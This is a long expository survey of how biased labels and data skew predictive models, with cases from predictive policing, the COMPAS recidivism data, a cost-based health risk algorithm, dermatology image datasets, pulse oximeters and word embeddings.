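Companies that sell crime-prediction software argue that victims' reports are free of the bias in arrests. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a feedback loop could still form, but say it would direct police towards places where residents are asking for help. That is a reasonable motive for patrols, but the argument assumes that victims everywhere are about equally willing to call the police.

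In Bogotá, Colombia, the share of crime victims who go to the police varies by district. In the first half of 2014, it ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts, according to a chamber of commerce survey that asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims and 13% of those had reported it, so police would have heard from about 2.3% of residents. In Antonio Nariño, the figures were 15% and 33%, so police would have heard from about 5%. Police records would make Antonio Nariño look more than twice as dangerous as Usaquén, although a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

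Akpinar and colleagues used these reporting rates to simulate six years of crime in the city, then trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day the model selected 50 hot spots, each one square kilometre. Usaquén received 20% of the hot spots that its true level of crime warranted, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126%. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, needed a crime rate 2.7 times as high as one in Kennedy to be flagged. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the earthquake-style algorithm is not the cause.

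Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate from the survey. This brought the number of hot spots in many districts close to the correct figure, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares because the survey gives only one rate for a whole district, even though some parts are missing more records than others. A complete correction would need a separate representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

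Bogotá's reporting rates are lower than those in the United States, where a 2018 government report estimated that victims reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults (those without a weapon or serious injury) and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Reporting can also vary by race. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims were most likely to report an assault when both they and the offender were Black, at 44%, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. In that setting, victims' reports would overstate the share of assaults in which both people were Black.

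Researchers still struggle to model differences in crime reporting between neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, assumes that the police database contains every crime that happened and that the reporting rate is the same in every neighbourhood. The paper lists both assumptions as limitations and suggests that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer simulations.

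*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) audits police records instead of predicting crime. Its method finds areas with similar crime records and checks whether any area's reporting profile differs from its peers'. Auditors can use this to decide where to look, but an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime, according to the paper. Because the method compares police records only with other police records, it would probably also miss under-reporting that similar areas share.

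### Records made during unlawful policing

Even when a victim calls the police, officers decide what to record, and some have had reasons to record it wrongly. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes evidence from New York that commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, which kept the figures for serious crime low. Some officers also planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. These practices left real offences out of the data and added false ones, and no adjustment for detection rates can remove the false ones. This bias is implicit because a false arrest looks the same in a database as a sound one.

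Richardson and colleagues identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while government investigations or court-supervised agreements were addressing corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police work. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the software. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. These findings do not prove that the misconduct changed any predictions. Police forces and companies disclosed so little about their systems that the researchers could seldom trace what went into them.

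A federal investigation of the Chicago Police Department, which reviewed records from 2011 to 2016, found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents, as well as incidents in which video contradicted officers' written reports. From 2012, the department used versions of its Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Several of the inputs were counts of arrests for violence, weapons or narcotics, whether or not the person was convicted. The data made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people.

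Lum and Isaac describe how, in late 2013, a police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence, but he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list".

### The COMPAS data from Broward County

Many US judges also see a score estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The tools that produce these scores usually use a new arrest as the label for a new crime. The best-known is COMPAS, from a company then called Northpointe. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes how ProPublica's journalists used names and dates of birth to match the scores with court records. They also collected jail and prison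 records. The data cover 11,757 people awaiting trial, with their demographic details, criminal histories, scores and later arrests. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which began a long dispute over which measure of fairness such a score should satisfy.

Researchers mostly use a smaller file of 7,214 people, which ProPublica made to study who was arrested again within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica selected these people. The data on later arrests ended at the start of April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had not been rearrested, but kept the 998 who had. Including those 998 people raises the file's two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

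The correction does not change ProPublica's central finding, which concerned the false positive rate, the share of people not rearrested who had received a medium or high score. The mistake added only people who were rearrested, so this rate stays at 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The correction does change other results, such as the share of people with medium or high scores who were rearrested, which falls from 61% to 52%.

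Barenstein thinks it unlikely that Northpointe made a similar mistake when it built COMPAS, and suggests that the mistake may have limited practical importance. It matters more for researchers who train new models on the file, since these models would learn to overestimate everyone's risk. The mistake went unnoticed for a long time, even by Northpointe, which used the same data in its rebuttal of ProPublica.

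Measurement problems remain after the 998 rows are removed. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, describe problems in nearly every part of datasets like this one. The label is rearrest, which depends on policing as well as on behaviour. Broward County's two-year window also counts arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although the score was meant to inform decisions before trial. The race column treats "Hispanic" as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. People in jail had little chance to be rearrested, a problem known as selective labels.

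Records of past arrests have the same weakness as the label. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests on a white man's record were a sign of real trouble, but on a Black man's record they suggested only that he had been living in the city, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. A model given only the number of arrests cannot make that distinction. The COMPAS questionnaire also asks whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, which again introduces differences between districts.

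Bao and colleagues conclude that these datasets are poor benchmarks for fairness methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* credits the COMPAS data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but cites advice against using the data to demonstrate new techniques, because results presented without context could mislead people debating criminal justice.

### Arrests for violent crime

Some criminologists have suggested a way to avoid the problem, which is to count only arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over these, and the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches the descriptions that victims give in national surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim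 and one offender, and the records listed both as Black or white. The researchers calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Arrest data for robbery and assault are skewed in the opposite direction from Oakland's drug arrest data. Black offenders were less likely to be arrested for these crimes, so arrests understate their share of the incidents known to police.

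Much of Tennessee's gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% were Black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

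Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Part of the variation may also come from record-keeping, since a force that failed to submit incidents without an arrest would appear to have a high arrest rate. When the researchers adjusted statistically for each crime's circumstances, the remaining link between the offender's race and arrest was mostly small, and its direction depended on the sample of crimes. They therefore draw no conclusion about the effect of race itself.

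Arrest rates differ enough between places to bias a risk model. Someone who commits a simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be labeled "rearrested" as someone who commits one in Memphis. A model trained on data from both cities would tend to underestimate the risk posed by people who resemble Memphis offenders. It would also underestimate the risk that people who commit rape will do so again, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Adjusting for each city's arrest rate would not fully correct these errors, because the federal data include only incidents that police knew about. In 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

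## Health records and medical images

Medical bills and hospital records show the care people received, so a patient who needed treatment but did not get it can look healthier than they are. A model trained on such records may give that patient lower priority than someone less ill. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this in software that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

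### Cost as a proxy for need

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and medical costs. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

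The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not their race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Health systems then treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. Whenever a white patient just above the threshold had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile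 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

However, the scores predicted cost with about equal accuracy for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores could predict cost well and still understate how sick Black patients were, because their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average costs would have hidden this gap, since Black patients had more illnesses and therefore higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540).

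Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish why less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Distrust and discrimination may also play a part. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

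The underlying problem is similar to the one with arrests as a proxy for crimes:

cost = illness × spending per unit of illness.

A score is calibrated for an outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of their group. If spending on equally sick people differs between two groups, a score calibrated for cost will generally not be calibrated for illness.

Suppose groups A and B each have 600 patients. In each group, 100 people have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to six. The groups are equally ill, but each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A and only $1,500 in group B. A programme gives its 400 places to the patients with the highest predicted costs.

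| Chronic conditions | Annual cost in group A | Annual cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $12,000 (selected) | $9,000 (selected) |
| 5 | $10,000 (selected) | $7,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (selected) | $6,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

Group A gets 300 places and group B gets 100, even if every cost prediction is exactly right. The programme accepts 100 people from A with four conditions and turns away 100 people from B with five. Ranking patients by their number of conditions would instead give each group 200 places.

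The model can do this without data on anyone's group. If costs are steady from year to year, last year's cost and the number of conditions are enough to predict next year's cost exactly. Without last year's cost, the model would predict $1,750 per condition for everyone. Its cost predictions would be too low for A and too high for B, but it would select 200 people from each group. An input that improves the model's predictions of the label can therefore make it worse at finding the sickest patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the care-management case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies.

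This bias is implicit, since every bill can be accurate and no single bill shows that a patient went without care. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect it only because they also had medical records.

### Retraining on other labels

The developers had reason to predict cost, because care-management programmes are meant partly to save money and insurers already have good records of what they pay. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes mainly prevent emergencies and can increase spending on primary care, so total cost is a poor guide to who will benefit.

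The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then looked at the patients each model scored in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
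|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% by predicted risk. The illness-based ranking predicted spending less well, although its top 3% still accounted for about an eighth of all costs.

The 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the earlier simulation, which swapped patients according to the conditions they actually had. A model cannot know those conditions in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve, while the 46.5% describes the size of the gap in the original scores.

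Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the same sample, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The replication also suggests that collecting more records would not have solved the problem, since the bias persisted with millions of patients.

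Developers may be able to compare labels before collecting data on that scale. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a tool called AEquity identified the least biased of the same three labels using data from only 1,024 patients, balanced by race. Developers still have to think of the alternative labels and obtain data for them.

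### Missing skin tones

Medical image datasets are often biased because some groups of patients are almost absent from them. Dermatologists commonly describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest) to type VI (the darkest). In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (2021), Wen, Khan and colleagues searched for every public dataset that developers could use to train a skin-cancer model and found 21 that were freely available, with 106,950 images in total.

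Most of the images came with the patient's age and sex, but only 2,236 (2.1%) were labelled with a skin type. Another 200 images came from a dataset reported to contain only skin of type II or III. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI, together less than half a percent. Ethnicity was known for 1,585 images, none of them from a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

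The number of images showing dark skin among the other 104,514 is unknown, because the datasets do not record skin tone for them. The datasets' origins suggest the number is small. Of the 14 datasets with a recorded country of origin, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, so even a dataset representative of skin-cancer patients could have too few images of dark skin. Wen and colleagues note that the disease can look different on darker skin and that patients with darker skin have worse outcomes.

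### Tests on dark skin

For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics to measure the effect on accuracy. The set, called Diverse Dermatology Images, has 208 images of skin types I–II, 241 of types III–IV and 207 of types V–VI. A biopsy had established whether each growth was cancerous. The researchers matched light-skinned patients to dark-skinned ones as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and photograph date, so that differences in these would not distort the comparison.

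Researchers used a new set of images to test three models that distinguish cancerous from benign skin growths. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign growth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test images, but they scored between 0.56 and 0.67 on the new set, and all three did worse on dark skin than on light skin.

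| Model | Light skin (I–II) | Dark skin (V–VI) | Light skin after fine-tuning | Dark skin after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

At the thresholds their developers might have used in practice, ModelDerm and DeepDerm missed a much larger share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin. ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin (about 20 of 49) and 12% of those on dark skin (about 6 of 48). DeepDerm detected 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin. The HAM 10000 model missed nearly all cancers, regardless of skin tone.

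Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small new dataset. When Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on the diverse images, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin disappeared, without reducing accuracy for light-skinned patients. This is the most direct evidence that adding under-represented patients can close such a gap. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they lacked access to its internal parameters.

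The evidence is limited, however, because the two matched groups contained only 97 cancers in total. The fine-tuning images also came from the same clinics as the test images, so the models may do less well elsewhere. Their scores remained well below those on the original tests, partly because doctors mostly biopsy growths that look suspicious, which makes the benign images in this set unusually hard to classify.

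An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), retrained DeepDerm on the old images using three methods meant to even out performance across groups. The gap remained, with AUCs of 0.60–0.62 on light skin and 0.45–0.50 on dark skin. The researchers concluded that the fault lay in the training data, not the methods. However, the old images had no skin types attached, so the methods had to balance performance across image sources instead. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the methods could have achieved with skin types recorded.

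New images also need reliable labels. Many developers ask dermatologists to label photographs by eye, so Daneshjou and colleagues had three dermatologists judge the same images and took the majority opinion. The majority recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin but 59% of those on dark skin. The gap was wider for common diseases, at 93% against 62%. At the overall rates, such labels would mark 28 of every 100 cancers on light skin and 41 of every 100 on dark skin as benign, and a model trained on them would learn those errors.

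More recent reviews still find unequal accuracy. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combined 18 studies and found an overall AUC of about 0.88, with accuracy tending to be higher for skin types I–III than for types IV–VI. Newer kinds of model show similar differences. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) evaluated SkinGPT-4, which comments on skin images in text, and reports a 0.10 gap in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin tones, based on a dermatologist's ratings.

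The Fitzpatrick skin-type scale may also make the results less reliable. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether it is valid and repeatable enough for testing fairness. The same review reports that chest X-ray models also miss disease more often in some groups than in others, even though chest X-ray datasets are much larger than Diverse Dermatology Images.

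### Instruments that measure groups differently

A dataset can include plenty of people from every group and still be biased if the measuring instrument is more accurate for some groups than others. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A blood sample from an artery gives a direct measurement, but doctors use the clip far more often because it is quick and painless.

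At the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, many patients on extra oxygen had an oximeter reading and a measurement of their true oxygen level within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92–96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has since summarised a comparison of more than 128,000 pairs of readings from three US academic medical centres, in which Black patients were again significantly more likely to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed.

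These errors exist before anyone assembles a dataset. If a hospital stores 1,000 readings of 92–96% from Black patients and 1,000 from white patients, and the Michigan rates apply, about 117 of the readings from Black patients and 36 from white patients were taken when the patient's true oxygen level was dangerously low. A model trained on these readings as if they were accurate will underestimate how ill those patients are, and adding records from more Black patients would not correct the error.

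Developers could check oximeter readings against arterial samples, but doctors take these mostly from people who are already seriously ill, so the error rate among other patients may differ. Correcting every reading by the patient's recorded race would be crude, since race is only a rough guide to skin colour and the arterial oxygen level was at least 88% for nearly nine in ten of the Michigan readings from Black patients.

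### Searching for hidden shortcuts

A model's errors may also come from something nobody thought to compare between patients. Suppose a cancer clinic supplies 500 skin images, 80% of them malignant, and a general clinic supplies another 500, 10% of them malignant. A model that can identify the clinic from the quality of the camera can classify 85% of the images correctly without using any information about the skin. Researchers call this a shortcut. It fails on photographs taken with a phone, and it particularly harms a group of patients who mostly attend the general clinic, because the model will tend to classify their cancers as benign.

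Real models have learned similar shortcuts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), one model associated the marks doctors draw on skin with cancer and produced 40% more false alarms when an image contained them. Rulers can mislead a model in the same way because cancer clinics often photograph growths next to a ruler.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that searches for such shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It extends the approach of *Data AUDIT* (2023), which screened medical images, to text and tables. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, G-AUDIT measures utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can work out the attribute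 from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public set of 25,331 skin images. The year of collection and the image height and width ranked highest, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Their utility was about 0.05 and their detectability was between 0.86 and 0.89. The researchers estimate that a model that relied on one of these attributes could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case.

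Skin colour had a utility of zero, meaning that it did not predict the diagnosis within the dataset. A model trained on the images could still work less well on some skin tones. If almost every image shows light skin, skin colour can predict very little, and the model can fail on dark skin because it was trained on so few examples.

G-AUDIT also examined 5,201 passages from medical records that experts had labelled for stigmatising language, such as wording that casts doubt on a patient's honesty. In two of the three labelling tasks, the label was more strongly associated with the clinical specialty than with the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still make different errors for different groups, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these records were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

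### Documenting health data

Such tools can examine only the attributes that a dataset records. Wen and colleagues had called for reporting standards for skin images, and three of them later worked on STANDING Together, an international set of recommendations for health data of all kinds. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published the final version in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* in December 2024. More than 350 people from 58 countries voted on drafts over four rounds, according to *Data Fit for Health Equity*. Under the recommendations, dataset makers should report limitations and biases more openly, and developers should look for ways bias could enter as they build a model.

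Many skin-image datasets do not report skin type or tone. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* examined 54 datasets and found that few reported skin type. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* counted 35 public datasets, only three of which explicitly included skin tone. The largest shared archive, which appears in more than half of the reviews that paper covered, does not record skin type systematically.

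## Word associations in large text collections

News articles, books and web pages carry stereotypes mainly through which words their writers put near each other. A program that processes millions of sentences like "The nurse said she would call back" will link nursing with women, even though each sentence is unobjectionable on its own. Researchers mostly measure such links with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Engineers have used embeddings in web search, in programs that read CVs and in tools that judge whether a piece of writing is favourable, so stereotypes in the embeddings can affect people.

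### From neighbouring words to vectors

GloVe, a widely used embedding program, first counts how often each word appears within about ten words of every other word. It then gives each word a vector, typically a list of 300 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they roughly reproduce the counts:

w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j ≈ log X_ij.

X_ij is the number of times word j appears near word i, with closer neighbours counting for more. The vector w_i stands for word i, and u_j stands for word j as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The constants b_i and c_j adjust for some words being common everywhere. Another program, word2vec, learns by predicting a word's neighbours. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) explain in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that a common version of word2vec in effect approximates a table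 of pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence introduced earlier.

Three hundred numbers cannot store a word's exact relations with millions of others, so the program has to compress them. As a result, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors even if they rarely appear together. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" end up close because both appear in sentences about cities. This can correct a misleading count. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention gender when it is the expected one. Counting only those phrases would suggest that nursing is a male job. In the embedding, "nurse" is closer to "female" because the other words that appear near it outweigh the effect of "male nurse".

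Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (|x| × |y|),

where |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### A reaction-time test and its counterpart for text

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998, measures how easily a person pairs two ideas. The person uses two keys to sort words on a screen as fast as possible. In one round, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round. Psychologists divide the difference between the average response times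 (on a logarithmic scale) by their standard deviation to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The race version of the Implicit Association Test replaces flowers and insects with first names typical of European Americans and African Americans. Many Americans who report almost no racial preference still respond faster when European American names share a response key with pleasant words.

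In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this procedure to embeddings by replacing reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association score of a single target word w is

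s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B.

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y.

For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers per word. Let A contain only "love", with the vector (1, 0), and B contain only "filth", with the vector (0, 1).

| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "filth" | Association score |
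|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| daisy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| bee | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| wasp | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The flowers' mean score is 0.44 and the insects' is −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so the effect size is about 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, the difference and the standard deviation would both be a tenth as large, and the effect size would still be 1.76. A large effect size therefore means the two sets of words separate cleanly, even if each association is weak.

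A permutation test then checks whether an arbitrary division of the target words would produce as large a difference. It subtracts the total score for Y from the total for X, and repeats this for every way of dividing the same words into two equal sets. The p-value is the proportion of divisions that give a higher result. The four words here can be divided in six ways, and none gives a higher result than flowers against insects. But the true division would rank first one time in six by chance, so four words are far too few for a meaningful test. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 divisions.

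### Human stereotypes in web text

Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made GloVe embedding, built from 840 billion words of web pages, and took their word lists from published psychological studies. They began with flowers and insects because the preference for flowers is nearly universal and inoffensive. They then tested social stereotypes and repeated all the tests on a word2vec embedding built from about 100 billion words of Google News.

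| Comparison | Effect size in people | Web pages | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
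| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names more pleasant than old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Every association in the web text ran in the same direction as in people. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the sizes are not comparable, because the IAT's effect size describes variation among people or trials, while WEAT's describes variation among words. So the 1.81 for careers doesn't mean that gender bias is more than twice as strong in the web text as in the people who took the test.

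The association between race and pleasantness was less than half as large in Google News as in the other text collection, and the association between age and pleasantness disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller size of Google News, in which many of the names are rare and their vectors unreliable. Journalists may also write about people differently than other writers on the web do, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

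The researchers also tested the names from a hiring experiment in which economists sent nearly 5,000 CVs, differing only in the applicant's name, in response to 1,300 job advertisements. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the web embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names, with an effect size of 1.50. This fits the idea that employers absorbed the same associations from language, but it does not show that the associations caused their decisions.

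Some associations match actual gender proportions. Across 50 occupations, an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of its US workforce in 2015. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the proportion of people with that name who are women was 0.84. The embedding cannot separate facts about who works as a nurse from beliefs about who should.

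Caliskan and colleagues found similar stereotypes in Google Translate. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", but the service translated two Turkish sentences with that pronoun as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". In an earlier version of the paper, Caliskan and colleagues (2016) consider a simple tool that would score film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word's associations are. Replacing a European American name with an African American one would lower a review's score, even if the opinion of the film stayed the same.

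### Gender in the news and in a century of books

Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes in the same Google News embedding, even though professional journalists wrote most of the underlying text. They used differences between word vectors, which can represent relationships between words. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". The same arithmetic on "computer programmer" gives "homemaker".

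To search more systematically, the researchers had a program find pairs of words that differ in roughly the same way as "she" and "he". Ten US crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers rated the analogy appropriate for 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", and stereotypical for 29, such as "sewing" and "carpentry" or "nurse" and "surgeon".

Some of the bias appeared between words that do not mention gender. On a line from "softball" to "football", the word "receptionist" lay near the "softball" end. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Deleting explicitly male and female words from a collection would not remove such links.

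Their remedy was to find a gender direction g in the embedding, from ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and to subtract each neutral word's component along it:

new w = w − (w · g) g,

where g has length 1. The program then rescales the word's vector to length 1. Afterwards a word such as "nurse" leans neither way along g. However, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, other researchers found that they could still sort words by gender after this treatment. Ten pairs of words do not capture everything that distinguishes writing about men from writing about women.

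Embeddings can also exaggerate associations in the text they come from. Ethayarajh and colleagues built a word2vec embedding from Wikipedia and compared each word's gender association in the embedding with the value its co-occurrences in the text would predict. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.19 to 1.05, while "architect" was slightly female in the text and became male in the embedding. The researchers attribute these changes to compression pulling together words with similar neighbours, so that "nurse" also picks up associations from other words that appear in similar sentences. An embedding score is therefore good evidence that a text collection is skewed, but it does not reliably measure the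 exact size of the skew.

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tracked stereotypes over time using nine existing embeddings, each built from one decade of twentieth-century books and other American texts. For each decade, they averaged the vectors of female words and male words separately, then compared each occupation's distance from the two averages.

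In every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, occupations with more women in the US census lay closer to the female words, and a given score corresponded to about the same share of women in each decade. In the more recent Google News embedding, women's share of an occupation explained 46% of the variation in its gender association. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 that Valentini and colleagues found by counting words in Wikipedia.

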